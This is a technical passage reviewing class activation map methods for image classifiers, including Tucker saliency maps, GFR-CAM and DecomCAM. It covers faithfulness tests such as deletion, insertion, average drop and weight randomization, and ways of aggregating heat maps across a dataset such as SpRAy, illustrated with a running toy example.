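Flattening the grid discards information about which positions share a row or a column. Bouayed, Deslauriers-Gauthier and colleagues (2025) argue in *CNN Interpretability with Multivector Tucker Saliency Maps for Self-Supervised Models* that Eigen-CAM therefore doesn't use the structure of the activations. Their Tucker Saliency Map keeps one image's activations as a block with separate axes for channel, height and width. A Tucker decomposition produces a set of vectors for each axis and a core array that combines them. The method weights the feature maps by the first channel vector, sums them and takes the absolute value at each position.

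The multivector version makes one such map from each channel vector, multiplies map i by σᵢ/σ₁, and adds the results. In image 1, the second vector gives −0.8 on the beak and 2.1 on each water cell, and σ₂/σ₁ is 0.67. The combined map has 4.4 + 0.67 × 0.8 = 4.9 on the beak and 0.8 + 0.67 × 2.1 = 2.2 on each water cell. This makes the water 45% as bright as the beak, up from 19%. Bouayed and colleagues built a multivector version of Eigen-CAM in the same way.

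They first tested the maps on three classifiers, using the 50,000 ImageNet validation images. Their main measure, Average Drop, is the percentage by which the probability of the correct class falls when the image is masked with the map, counting any rise as zero. A lower score is better. They then tested five self-supervised networks, which learn from unlabelled images and output a list of numbers, called an encoding, instead of class scores.

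| Average Drop (%) | Grad-CAM | Eigen-CAM | Tucker | Multivector Eigen-CAM | Multivector Tucker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 13.0 | 38.5 | 16.9 | 22.7 | 16.3 |
| VGG-16 | 17.6 | 47.3 | 26.7 | 25.6 | 22.0 |
| ConvNeXt | 32.5 | 36.2 | 30.9 | 37.9 | 31.8 |
| MoCo v2 (self-supervised) | – | 38.4 | 21.0 | 19.2 | 16.4 |
| SwAV (self-supervised) | – | 31.9 | 14.6 | 16.4 | 13.9 |
| Barlow Twins (self-supervised) | – | 41.7 | 21.4 | 19.0 | 16.6 |
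| VICRegL, ResNet-50 (self-supervised) | – | 42.2 | 20.3 | 18.1 | 16.3 |
| VICRegL, ConvNeXt (self-supervised) | – | 40.7 | 17.4 | 17.1 | 17.9 |

Bouayed and colleagues summarise the Tucker map's gain over Eigen-CAM as about 50%. This is a relative change in the scores, not in how often the maps are right. Average Drop fell by 56% on ResNet-50, 43% on VGG-16 and only 15% on ConvNeXt. (They give 57% for VGG-16, but that is the share of the drop that remained.) On the self-supervised networks, Average Drop fell by 45–57%.

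Self-supervised networks have no class probabilities, so the researchers gave the masked images to a separate, ordinary classifier with a matching architecture. Those Average Drop figures therefore show what the classifier depended on, which may differ from what the self-supervised network used. The researchers also tested the network more directly by comparing its encodings of the full and masked images. The squared difference was 32–73% smaller with the Tucker map than with Eigen-CAM. The Tucker map also overlapped more with object outlines in PASCAL VOC photographs, at 28–40% against 21–26% for Eigen-CAM.

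All the masking tests favour broad maps, because a map that left the whole image visible would have an Average Drop of zero. The Tucker maps highlighted more of each image, and their better overlap suggests that much of the extra area was on objects.

The Tucker decomposition itself probably didn't produce the gain. The published code keeps every component on every axis, so the height and width vectors only rotate the positions among themselves, which doesn't affect how the channels vary together. The first channel vector is then exactly the v₁ from an SVD of the uncentred table, and the Tucker map for image 1 is again 4.4 on the beak and 0.8 on each water cell. The Eigen-CAM software in the comparison centres the table and removes negative values, while the Tucker code does neither. These two differences probably explain the gain. Running Eigen-CAM without either step would be an easy way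 to check, and would also save time because the Tucker map took about 2.5 times as long to compute.

### Splitting one map into several

One can also show each component as its own map instead of adding them together. Muhammad and Yeasin did this for two photographs with several objects, using the second component to show support for other categories. In image 1, the second component is mostly water, but its channel weights (−0.33, 0.28, 0.90) are not a multiple of the water pattern q = (0, 1, 2). The beak and water patterns overlap in channel 2, so they are not at right angles, and an SVD cannot return both exactly.

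In *GFR-CAM*, Safavigerdini, Yaghooti and colleagues produce a sequence of maps. They find the direction in which the activations vary most, make a map from it, subtract what that direction accounts for, and repeat on the remainder. They argue that later components from principal component analysis (PCA), which Eigen-CAM uses, are often noise, while their procedure, based on Gram–Schmidt orthogonalisation, finds meaningful parts.

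With the settings they chose, however, the two procedures are mathematically the same. They also considered subtracting products of components, but adopted the linear version, which was the fastest. This version replaces each row x of the table with x − (x · v₁)v₁. The strongest direction in what remains is v₂, the second direction that PCA would find in the same table. The differences they report between GFR-CAM and Eigen-CAM must therefore come from another step, such as centring or the treatment of negative values.

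The measurements for the later maps are also hard to interpret. Average Drop measures how much of its confidence in the class the network loses when only the highlighted region remains. On a Swin transformer, it was 80% with GFR-CAM and 91% with Eigen-CAM for the second map, and 87% and 94% for the third. Such large drops could mean the map is noise, but they would also occur if the map correctly marked a second object of another class. The better evidence is visual. In one photograph, separate maps marked a lizard's head and its limbs. Safavigerdini and colleagues found that maps after the third were often redundant.

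*DecomCAM* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) makes the components specific to a class. It multiplies each feature map by its Grad-CAM weight and keeps the channels with the largest weights, 100 by default. It then applies an SVD to these weighted maps and keeps the top components, usually 10, as "sub-maps". To combine them, it makes one copy of the image per sub-map, sharp where the sub-map is strong and blurred elsewhere. A sub-map gets more weight the more its copy raises the class score above that of a fully blurred image.

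For "bird" in image 1, the first sub-map has 1.12 on the beak and 0.12 on each water cell. The second has −0.05 on the beak and 0.22 on each water cell, so it isolates the spurious cue. "Lake" has only one sub-map, which marks only the water. Yang and colleagues rescale every sub-map to run from 0 to 1, which makes the water in the second "bird" sub-map look as strong as the beak in the first.

Yang and colleagues tested DecomCAM on convolutional versions of CLIP, a network that scores how well an image matches a text. On ImageNetV2, where they searched for single objects, box accuracy on the smaller of two networks was 57.0% with DecomCAM, 46.2% with Grad-CAM++ and 41.7% with Eigen-CAM. They kept only one component for this test, so splitting the map cannot have caused the improvement. On COCO, whose photographs contain many objects, they kept 20 components, and DecomCAM scored 17.8% against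 11.5% for Eigen-CAM. For parts of objects, where splitting should be most useful, DecomCAM and Eigen-CAM scored almost the same on the smaller network (12.2% and 11.9%) and both scored 11.2% on the larger one.

They also checked whether sub-maps match human-annotated parts. The first sub-map matched some part in 67% of cases by a strict box-based measure, and in 100% by a measure that only requires the map's peak to fall inside a part. The second measure is easy to meet, because a peak almost anywhere on a fully annotated object falls inside some part. From the third sub-map on, the examples became noisier.

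### Why components from separate images need not match

Across a thousand images, the first component from one of these methods may represent different patterns. In the three-image example, it is mostly beak in image 1, entirely beak in image 2 and entirely water in image 3. Averaging the first components would mix the two patterns and leave out the water in image 1 that went into the second component.

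The numbering reflects only how strong each pattern is within its own image. If the beak's activations in image 1 were half as large, water would become the first component and beak the second. At some size in between, the two patterns are equally strong, and the first component mixes them evenly while the second contrasts them. A small change in the photograph can then change both components.

With Eigen-CAM, one could try to match components across images by comparing their channel weights, since every image uses the same channels. For example, the second component of image 1 and the first component of image 3 have a cosine similarity of 0.93, where 1 would mean identical directions. Matching is harder with DecomCAM, which selects and weights the channels separately for each image. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their sub-maps describe only individual images, and leave a joint decomposition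 of all the images in a category to future work. When they summarised whole categories, they counted how often sub-maps matched annotated parts, such as the body of an aeroplane, so they relied on human labels to match sub-maps across images.

### When a class-blind map is useful

Grad-CAM needs a class score to differentiate, which a self-supervised network does not have. Eigen-CAM and the Tucker map need only the activations, so they can show which regions dominate a layer before anyone trains a classifier on it. Bouayed and colleagues compared maps of a photograph of a gymnast. The maps for a classifier marked the gymnast and the balance beam, while those for self-supervised networks also marked the crowd. The researchers suggest that the background helps a self-supervised network tell photographs apart, as it is trained to do.

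Grad-CAM can work without classes if there is another number to explain. For example, the software library by Gildenblat and contributors (2021) lets users choose the similarity between two images' encodings as the target. The resulting map shows which regions make one image resemble the other, whereas Eigen-CAM shows the strongest pattern in the layer's activations without comparing images.

Segmentation networks, which assign a class to every pixel, also lack a single class score. *Trustworthy AI-based crack-tip segmentation using domain-guided explanations* (2025) creates one for Grad-CAM by averaging a class's scores over all pixels, but applies Eigen-CAM unchanged. This makes Eigen-CAM convenient for inspecting a layer, but explaining why the network labelled certain pixels as a crack tip still requires a method that uses the output.

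## Testing whether a heat map is faithful

The most direct way to test a heat map is to remove the regions it marks and run the network again. If the class score depends on those regions, it should fall quickly.

### Deletion and insertion

The two standard versions of this test, deletion and insertion, come from *RISE* (2018). Deletion removes the pixels from hottest to coolest and plots the class probability against the fraction removed. The score is the area under this curve, and a small area is good because the probability fell early. Insertion starts from a blank or blurred image and restores the pixels in the same order, so a large area is good.

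For image 1 of the three-image example, the Grad-CAM map has 1.5 on the beak cell and 0.25 on each water cell. To keep the arithmetic short, we can zero cells of the layer instead of pixels, use the bird score instead of a probability, and skip the empty cell, whose removal changes nothing. If we zero the cells from hottest to coolest, the score goes 2, 0.5, 0.25, 0. With straight lines between these points, the area under the curve is (2/2 + 0.5 + 0.25 + 0/2)/3 = 0.58. If we zero them from coolest to hottest, the score goes 2, 1.75, 1.5, 0, and the area is 1.42. A map that ranks the cells at random has an expected area of 1, the average over all orders.

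Inserting the cells from hottest to coolest also gives 1.42. The score in this network is a sum of separate contributions, so the deletion and insertion areas for the same order always add up to 2, and the second test adds no information. In most real networks features interact, and the two tests can disagree, as in the earlier example of a picture with two birds.

Both tests use only the order of the pixels. A map with 0.26 on the beak and 0.25 on each water cell would also get 0.58, although it makes the beak look hardly more important than the water. *DeepFaith* (Guo, Ding and colleagues, 2025) separates tests of order from tests of amounts. One test of amounts removes many sets of pixels and correlates each set's total heat with the resulting fall in the score. The Grad-CAM map for image 1 gets a perfect 1, because removing any set of cells lowers the score by exactly their total heat.

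The shape of a map also affects its scores. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) found that sharper maps did better on deletion and more spread-out maps did better on insertion, but this doesn't always hold. In Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues' brain scans, the finely detailed two-layer version of SVD-Fusion CAM had the best insertion area of ten maps (0.847) but came seventh on deletion (0.510, against 0.465 for Grad-CAM). They suggest that removing the scattered pixels picked out by a detailed map damages the image less than removing one solid patch. It is therefore worth reporting both areas.

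### Comparison with a random order

An area means little alone because it also depends on how confident the network is and how well its prediction survives damage to the image. Removing the same pixels in a random order gives a baseline. Three studies from 2026 used this baseline and got very different results. Ahmed and Syfullah (2026), in *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data*, tested a small convolutional network that recognises hand signs. *AgroVisNet* (2026) covers a network that recognises leaf diseases. Jia, Zhao and Li (2026), in *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection*, used wafer maps, small pictures that show which chips on a silicon wafer are defective.

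| Network and method | Test | Heat map | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand signs, Grad-CAM | Deletion (lower is better) | 0.081 | 0.211 |
| Hand signs, Grad-CAM | Insertion (higher is better) | 0.888 | 0.605 |
| Leaf diseases, better of two CAM methods | Insertion | 0.932 | 0.902 |
| Wafers, ResNet-18 with Grad-CAM | Deletion | 0.486 | 0.498 |
| Wafers, DenseNet-121 with Grad-CAM | Deletion | 0.544 | 0.508 |
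| Wafers, transformer with attention rollout | Deletion | 0.221 | 0.480 |

An insertion area of 0.932 is only slightly better than the 0.902 that a random order gets. The leaf fills most of each picture, so almost any sample of pixels probably shows enough of it. On the wafers, Grad-CAM ranked the pixels no better than chance for either convolutional network, although both networks classified the wafers well.

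Attention rollout, the method in the last row, multiplies a transformer's attention weights through all its layers to estimate how much each image patch reaches the output. Jia and colleagues also applied Grad-CAM to the same transformer and got a deletion area of 0.492, again about the same as random. They propose that an explanation method works best when it is based on the operations the network uses to pass information to its output.

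They also ran RISE on all four networks they compared. RISE treats the network as a black box. It covers the image with thousands of random masks and averages the masks, weighting each by the class probability the network gives the masked image. With RISE maps, the deletion areas were all between 0.09 and 0.13. The convolutional networks therefore did depend on particular pixels, which Grad-CAM had failed to identify.

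Grid size may explain much of this failure. The wafer images are only 64 pixels wide, and a standard ResNet-18 or DenseNet-121 reduces them to a 2 × 2 grid by its last layer. Jia and colleagues found that ResNet-18's Grad-CAM maps had nearly the same hot patch in the upper left corner for every type of defect. On 256-pixel-wide photographs of manufactured objects, where the standard grid would be 8 × 8, the results reversed. Grad-CAM on the ResNet had the best deletion area (0.413, against 0.886 for RISE), and attention rollout on the transformer did poorly (0.770). Jia and colleagues attribute the reversal mainly to using pretrained networks for the photographs.

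Grad-CAM does not always fail on transformers. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen, 2026) tested class-specific methods on a transformer that classifies breast scans, and Grad-CAM tied for the best deletion area (0.336, against 0.512 for a random order). HiResCAM, whose guarantee does not cover such a network, got 0.417. How well a method matches the architecture can make a large difference, but these results don't support a rule for choosing a method without testing it.

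Some comparisons are also unfair because only some of the methods use the class being explained. When Poolpol and colleagues averaged Grad-CAM maps over all classes, using absolute gradients, the deletion area rose from 0.336 to 0.475. Attention rollout, which does not use the class, scored 0.413. If Grad-CAM beats Eigen-CAM on a deletion test, part of the difference may arise because Grad-CAM uses the class and Eigen-CAM does not.

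### What to put in place of the removed pixels

A network can't process a missing pixel, so a deletion test has to replace each deleted pixel with some other value. The resulting image is often unlike anything in the training data, so the class probability may fall because the replaced region looks strange rather than because evidence was lost.

Poolpol and colleagues measured how much the choice of replacement matters by repeating the deletion test with four replacements. The dark and bright values lay outside the range of real scans. Attention masking, which is available only for transformers, removes a patch from the calculation without changing its pixels.

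| Replacement | Random order | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|
| Extremely dark | 0.355 | 0.347 |
| Extremely bright | 0.409 | 0.332 |
| Darkest value in the image | 0.476 | 0.323 |
| Attention masking | 0.512 | 0.336 |

With the extremely dark replacement, removing random patches destroyed the prediction almost as fast as removing those Grad-CAM marked. All the methods had similar areas, between 0.346 and 0.358. The Grad-CAM column hardly changes across replacements, so the large differences in the random column show how much damage the replacement itself does.

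To address this objection, Hooker and colleagues removed the highest-ranked pixels from the training images, trained new networks on what was left and measured how much accuracy fell. Poolpol and colleagues recount that several methods did little better than random rankings on this test. Retraining gets a network used to missing pixels, but it tests a different network from the one that produced the heat maps. In the bird example, if we removed the beak from every training image, a new network could learn to rely on the water and remain accurate, which would make a correct map of the original network look wrong.

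Another reply, ROAD ("remove and debias"), keeps the original network and replaces each removed pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours plus a little noise, so that the holes are less conspicuous. This takes much less computation than retraining, but the neighbouring pixels can put back some of the evidence that was removed.

Jia and colleagues encountered this problem when they replaced pixels with a blurred copy of the image. On the wafers, attention rollout had the best deletion area with zeros (0.221) and nearly the worst with blur (0.693). All the areas rose with blur, but Grad-CAM on ResNet-18 moved from third (0.486) to first (0.559). Blurring a small cluster of defects can leave enough of it for the network to recognise. Zero is a natural replacement for wafers because it is the background value, but this reasoning does not apply to photographs. A ranking of methods that holds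 for only one replacement is weak evidence of their relative faithfulness.

### Average drop, increase and gain

Average drop, which Bouayed and colleagues used for the Tucker maps, belongs to a quicker family of tests that multiply the image by the rescaled heat map and run the network once on the result. If Y is the class probability for the full image and O the probability for the masked one, the three usual measures are:

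- average drop, the mean of max(0, Y − O)/Y, where lower is better;
- average increase, the share of images for which O is greater than Y;
- average gain, the mean of max(0, O − Y)/(1 − Y).

None of these measures penalises a map for leaving too much of the image visible, which was already a problem in judging the broad Tucker maps.

*Revisiting The Evaluation of Class Activation Mapping for Explainability* (2021) demonstrates this weakness with a test case called Fake-CAM, whose map has the same high value at every pixel but one. Its average drop was between 0.15% and 0.38%, which is almost perfect, and its average increase was between 44% and 48%. Average increase is this high because changing one pixel moves the probability very slightly, up about as often as down, and the metric counts every rise equally, however small. Average gain weights each rise by its size, so Fake-CAM scores almost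 zero on it.

The same thing happens with image 1 if we mask the layer and use the bird score. Grad-CAM's rescaled map is 1 on the beak and 0.17 on each water cell, so the score falls to 1.58, a drop of 21%. A fake map that is 1 everywhere except in the empty cell keeps the full score of 2, a drop of 0%, so it does better on this test even though Grad-CAM's map shows every contribution correctly.

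In *SL-CBM*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) prefer average gain because it detects Fake-CAM. Their comparison includes a real case much like Fake-CAM. Grad-CAM maps for one ResNet-50-based model had an average drop of 0.63% and an average increase of 46%, but an average gain of only 0.65%. Maps from their new method had a worse average drop, 3.7%, but a higher average gain, 13.6%.

Another solution is to combine several measures. ADCC is the harmonic mean of three numbers: one minus the average drop, one minus the map's complexity (its total heat), and the map's coherency, which is how similar it stays when the method runs again on the masked image. Fake-CAM has the maximum complexity, so its ADCC is close to zero, but *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) shows that other naive maps can do well on both complexity and average drop. Masking the image with the complement of the map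 should cause a large drop if the map is faithful, but Fake-CAM passes this test too, because its complement hides everything except one pixel and the drop is nearly total.

Some newer methods produce maps by optimising these tests. *Metric-Guided Synthesis of Class Activation Mapping* (2025) searches for channel-weight formulas that score well on a measure the user chooses. *A Good Initialization Is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (Gu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) searches for the regions that best preserve the class score when everything else is hidden. Such a search can find regions that matter to the network, but a good result on the measure it optimised is not independent evidence that the map is faithful. These maps need a different test, or at least a different replacement for the hidden pixels.

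### Randomising the network's weights

Masking tests check whether the output depends on the marked regions. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested whether the map depends on the network. They replaced the trained weights with random numbers, starting at the output layer and working back towards the input, and compared the maps before and after. In a second check, they compared maps from networks trained on correct labels and on randomly shuffled labels. A map that hardly changes can't be explaining what the network learned. Grad-CAM passed these checks, while guided backpropagation, which produces crisp outlines of objects, failed.

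In the running example, replacing the bird weights (1, 1, 0) with (−0.5, 1, 0.5) lowers the Grad-CAM value on the beak from 1.5 to 0 and raises it on each water cell from 0.25 to 0.5. The Eigen-CAM map stays the same.

Later work disputed how much the checks prove. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argued that some of the failures came from the choice of tasks. If the object is the only thing in the picture, a trained and an untrained network may both respond to its outline, so similar maps are not evidence against the method. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2023), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found that uninformative maps can do very well, because maps of random noise from before and after randomization have nothing in common. They also showed that channels with large activations tend to keep a large influence after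 the layers above them are randomized, so even a faithful map should keep some resemblance to the original. Both criticisms are reasons not to rank methods by how much their maps change, though a map that does not change at all still needs an explanation.

Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues' results fit this more limited use. They randomised only the final classifier of a brain-scan network and measured the rank correlation between the old and new maps. The correlation was 1.000 for Eigen-CAM, 0.920 for LayerCAM, 0.683 for Grad-CAM++, 0.330 for Grad-CAM and 0.265 for HiResCAM. When they randomised deeper layers too, most of the gradient-based methods had correlations between about 0.26 and 0.36, and the differences between random draws were larger than the differences between methods.

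They conclude that Eigen-CAM and LayerCAM maps depend largely on image structure rather than on what the network learned, which goes too far for Eigen-CAM. Its correlation of 1.000 was inevitable because the method never uses the classifier, and the correlation fell to 0.539 once the middle layers were random, so the map does depend on learned features. LayerCAM's 0.920 is more worrying because that method is meant to be class-specific. It keeps only positive gradients, so with many channels and random weights its map may approximate the total activation in each cell.

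### Marking regions the network cannot use

Passing the randomisation checks does not make Grad-CAM faithful. In *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024) built a network for which part of the correct heat map is known in advance. They took VGG-16, removed its last pooling layer to get a 14 × 14 grid, and fixed at zero all weights connecting the bottom nine rows of the grid to the first fully connected layer. Because receptive fields overlap, some pixels below the upper edge of those rows still affect the rows above. The researchers traced these connections back to the input and found that the bottom 54 rows of pixels, 24% of the image, cannot affect the output.

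They then trained the network on ImageNet. Its top five answers included the correct class for 87.0% of images, compared with 90.4% for the same network without the wall, so it was still a realistic classifier. For one set of 100 test images, they joined the top of one photograph to the bottom of another of the same class. For a second set, they used an image generator to draw one animal on top of another. Images in both sets had a recognisable animal in the part that the network could not use.

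The measure is the size of the map in the band the network cannot use divided by the size of the whole map, where size is the square root of the sum of squared values. It should be zero for a faithful map. A uniform map would get about 49%.

| Method | Joined photographs | Generated images |
|---|---|---|
| HiResCAM | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Score-CAM | 19.9% | 18.5% |
| Ablation-CAM | 21.0% | 20.8% |
| Grad-CAM | 22.7% | 21.6% |
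| Grad-CAM++ | 28.8% | 28.5% |
| Opti-CAM | 32.7% | 32.0% |
| Eigen-CAM | 51.7% | 55.8% |

The cause is that most of these methods give each channel a single weight, a flaw that Draelos and Carin identified in Grad-CAM. Suppose we change the bird network so that channels 1 and 2 have a gradient of 0.5 in the top two cells and 0 in the bottom two. The water can no longer affect the score, but the average gradient is still 0.25, so Grad-CAM returns the same map as before, with 0.25 on each water cell. Score-CAM and Ablation-CAM choose their weights by masking the image or removing whole channels instead of using gradients, but they still apply one weight to an entire feature map. Taimeskhanov and colleagues proved that, in a simple network with random weights and more than 20 channels, the expected Grad-CAM value is positive wherever the image has any activity, including behind the wall.

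HiResCAM avoids this error, but its guarantee covers only grid cells, and enlarging the grid introduces a different error. HiResCAM's map was blank over the bottom 61% of the image, although only 24% was unusable.

### Overlap with an object is a different property

Many papers test heat maps by comparing them with boxes or outlines that people drew around objects. *RISE* rejected this as a test of faithfulness because the network may use evidence outside the outline, as it may have done with the gliomas.

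In *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026) tested whether localization and faithfulness improve together. They trained ResNet-50 to distinguish three types of brain tumour, using 3,064 scan slices from 233 patients. One version used the ordinary classification objective. The other added a term that rewards consistent explanations, meaning that flipping or cropping a scan should change its Grad-CAM map in the same way. Neither version used the tumour outlines in training. The researchers averaged the results over five-fold cross-validation, keeping all of each patient's slices in the same fold.

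| Measure | Ordinary training | With consistency term |
|---|---|---|
| Classification accuracy | 93.6% | 94.9% |
| Map's peak inside the tumour | 27.2% | 36.0% |
| Share of heat inside the tumour | 11.2% | 18.0% |
| Insertion area (higher is better) | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| Deletion area (lower is better) | 0.36 | 0.41 |
| IROF (higher is better) | 0.57 | 0.57 |

IROF is a version of deletion that removes whole regions of similar pixels. Both measures of overlap improved clearly, while insertion improved slightly, deletion got slightly worse and IROF stayed the same. The insertion and deletion scores varied by about 0.07 between rounds, so their small changes may be noise. These scores also come from two different networks, and can differ because one network is more confident than the other. Better overlap therefore came with no consistent gain in faithfulness, but the study does not show that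 the new maps were less faithful.

Akter and colleagues cite earlier work showing that the tumour type in this collection can be predicted from the surrounding anatomy and the choice of slice alone. For pituitary tumours, both versions had an accuracy above 94%, but the map's peak was inside the tumour in fewer than 13% of slices. The maps could be bad, or the network could have used the surroundings, and measuring overlap with the tumour can't distinguish the two.

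Jia and colleagues found the opposite combination on photographs of manufactured objects. The transformer's maps overlapped best with the true defects (0.244 on a scale from 0 to 1, against 0.133 for the ResNet with Grad-CAM) but had the worst deletion area of the four networks. Anyone who chose a method by overlap would have picked the maps that were worst at ranking the pixels the network depended on.

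### A minimum set of checks

The following checks start with the one that takes the least effort. A few hundred images are enough for most. Jia and colleagues used about 200 in their masking tests, as did *AgroVisNet*.

1. Compare the unscaled maps of several different images. If they are all zero, or all have the same hot patch, the method is not responding to the image. A very coarse grid is a likely cause.
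2. Replace the final layer's weights with random numbers and make the maps again. If a map stays almost the same, it can't explain why the network chose a class. A large change is only a minimum requirement, because random noise would pass too.
3. Plot deletion and insertion curves for the map and for several random orders. If the curves lie close together, the map does not rank the pixels usefully, however good its area looks. If it passes one test and fails the other, look for duplicated evidence, such as a second bird.
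4. Repeat the curves with a different replacement for the removed pixels. If the random curve falls as fast as the others, the replacement itself is destroying the prediction. If the ranking of two methods reverses, the test can't tell you which is better.
5. Unless the network ends in average pooling and one linear layer, cut the connections from part of the last grid to the output and make the map again. Any heat in those cells is an error. A method that fails here may also mark unused regions in the original network.
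6. Measure overlap with the object last, and report it separately. High overlap with a random-looking deletion curve means the method finds objects without explaining the prediction. Low overlap with a good deletion curve suggests that the network relies on the surroundings, which you can test by removing the background and keeping the object.

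## Combining many heat maps into a finding about the dataset

Even a faithful heat map explains only one prediction. To learn what a network does across a thousand images, one can make a map for each image and combine them, most simply by averaging.

### Averaging by position

In the three-image example, the bird maps have 1.5 on the beak, which is at the top left in image 1 and the top right in image 2. They have 0.25 on each water cell in images 1 and 3. The mean map has 0.5 in each top cell and 0.17 in each bottom cell. These values add up to 1.33, the mean bird score, but averaging spreads the beak's importance over both top corners, and no image has a moderately important feature in both.

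Smearing gets worse on finer grids, and it weakens features that move around more than features that stay in place. Suppose that in every image a beak contributes 1.5 in one random cell out of 49, and water contributes 0.25, always in the same bottom cell. Over many images the beak would average only 0.03 per cell, so the mean map would highlight the water, although the beak contributed six times as much.

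*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) averaged heat maps for two classifiers of PASCAL VOC photographs. (Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was watching its trainer's reactions.) One classifier was a convolutional network, and the other was a Fisher-vector classifier, an older design that summarises hand-designed descriptions of small image patches and feeds the summary to a linear model. The maps came from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which works backwards from the class score, dividing it among each layer's inputs in proportion to their contributions until it reaches the pixels.

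The Fisher-vector classifier's average map for boats was strongest at the bottom, where the water is. For horses it was strongest at the bottom and in the bottom left corner, where many of the photographs carry a source tag, a small copyright notice. The convolutional network's average maps showed only a patch around the centre, although its maps for single photographs followed the outlines of the boats.

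Averaging heat maps works when a position corresponds to the same thing in every image, as with a fixed camera over a conveyor belt or brain scans aligned to a common template. Murthy, Radhakrishnan and Sinha, in *Interpreting Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks in Neuroimaging*, produce one importance map for a population of people with Alzheimer's disease. They calculate it from the paths through a trained network instead of averaging heat maps, but the map can be interpreted anatomically only if each voxel (a 3D pixel) covers roughly the same part of the brain in every scan.

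When objects move, we can average over the objects instead. Lapuschkin and colleagues divided the mean positive relevance outside the object's box by the mean inside it, and averaged this ratio for each class. For image 1, with a box around the beak cell, the ratio is 0.25/1.5 = 0.17. The Fisher-vector classifier had much higher ratios than the convolutional network for most classes, so it relied more on the surroundings. They also followed a network as it learned the video game Breakout, in which a paddle bounces a ball against a wall of bricks. Relevance grew first on the ball, then on the paddle, and later on the tunnels that the network dug at the sides of the wall. Someone has to choose the objects beforehand, so these averages can't reveal a source tag that nobody has noticed.

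### Putting the maps on a common scale

An average also depends on how the maps are scaled. If the software first rescales each bird map to a maximum of 1, the mean becomes 0.33 in each top cell and 0.39 in each bottom cell. The water then looks more important than the beak, because the weak map for image 3 counts as much as the others.

Li, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2024), in *Integrated feature analysis for deep learning interpretation and class activation maps*, use one scale for the whole dataset. They collect the map values from all the images, find the 10th and 90th percentiles (P₁₀ and P₉₀), and convert each value x to tanh(αx + β). To put P₁₀ at 0.1 and P₉₀ at 0.9, the constants have to be

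α = (artanh 0.9 − artanh 0.1)/(P₉₀ − P₁₀) and β = artanh 0.1 − αP₁₀.

The tanh function compresses extreme values instead of cutting them off, and the method keeps negative values. With percentiles of 0 and 1.5 in the example, a water cell gets 0.32 in both image 1 and image 3. One drawback is that a cell with no contribution gets 0.1. Dividing every map by the same constant would also make the maps comparable and keep zero at zero.

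To test the scale, Li and colleagues added up the values in each map and correlated the totals with the class scores. They call this correlation consistency and measured it on eight datasets with four CAM methods. The table shows results for Grad-CAM and a pixel-wise version that works like HiResCAM. The last column is the average rise in correlation over all four methods, which they print as a percentage (23.1% for ImageNet).

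| Images | Grad-CAM, own scale | Grad-CAM, common scale | Pixel-wise, own scale | Pixel-wise, common scale | Average rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs | 0.892 | 0.999 | 0.891 | 0.999 | 0.231 |
| Cats and dogs | 0.754 | 0.995 | 0.686 | 0.999 | 0.516 |
| Handwritten digits | −0.678 | −0.811 | 0.545 | 0.999 | 0.155 |
| Arthritis MRI | 0.704 | 0.763 | 0.457 | 0.999 | 0.227 |
| Lung CT | 0.553 | 0.980 | 0.758 | 0.999 | 0.329 |
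| Chest X-rays | 0.849 | 0.983 | 0.827 | 0.999 | 0.107 |
| Breast ultrasound | 0.532 | 1.000 | 0.532 | 1.000 | 0.642 |
| Skin photographs | 0.946 | 0.999 | 0.945 | 0.999 | 0.171 |

Much of this near-perfect agreement follows from arithmetic. As in other networks with average pooling and one linear layer, the unscaled bird maps add up to the class scores, so the correlation is exactly 1. Rescaling each map separately changes the sums to 1.33, 1 and 2, and the correlation falls to −0.79. Using the same scale for every map avoids this drop. However, maps that put the whole score in an arbitrary corner would also get a correlation of 1, so consistency can't show that a map marks the right places.

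A common scale also can't fix a bad map. For the digits, where the classifier was a small transformer, Grad-CAM's correlation was negative and became more negative with the common scale. Li and colleagues attribute this to the averaging of gradients, which works poorly for digits because they are usually in the centre of the image.

Their analysis also scores each channel for each class by summing the weighted feature map over all positions, so that an object's location doesn't matter, and averaging the sums over the dataset. In the example, the three channels score 0.67, 0.67 and 0 for "bird". When the researchers kept only the top 5% of channels, accuracy fell from 98.5% to 96.2% on cats and dogs, and from 76.4% to 64.2% on breast ultrasound. On ImageNet, they had to keep the top 25%, which lowered accuracy from 70.6% to 68.9%. A short list of channels can thus account for most of a network's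 accuracy, but it doesn't identify what those channels detect, since half of channel 2's 0.67 comes from beaks and half from water.

### Grouping similar maps with SpRAy

Averaging the heat maps works only if one summary fits every image. Spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), introduced by Lapuschkin and colleagues, instead sorts the maps into groups, so a shortcut the network uses on a fifth of the images can form its own group.

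1. Choose a class and make a heat map for each of its images. The original method uses LRP.
2. Shrink the maps to the same small size. Lapuschkin and colleagues summed the relevance in blocks to get 20 × 20 grids, and found similar results with grids from 5 × 5 to 50 × 50.
3. Build a graph that links each map to the k maps most similar to it, with k equal to the logarithm of the number of maps.
4. Estimate the number of groups. Let W be a table with 1 for each linked pair and 0 elsewhere, and D a diagonal table with each map's number of links. The number of zero eigenvalues of D − W equals the number of groups with no links between them. Real groups usually share a few links, so look for several eigenvalues near zero followed by a jump, called an eigengap. (The published analysis normalises D − W by the numbers of links.)
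5. Assign each map to a group by running a standard clustering algorithm, such as k-means, on the eigenvectors.
6. Look at the images and maps in each group and work out what they have in common.

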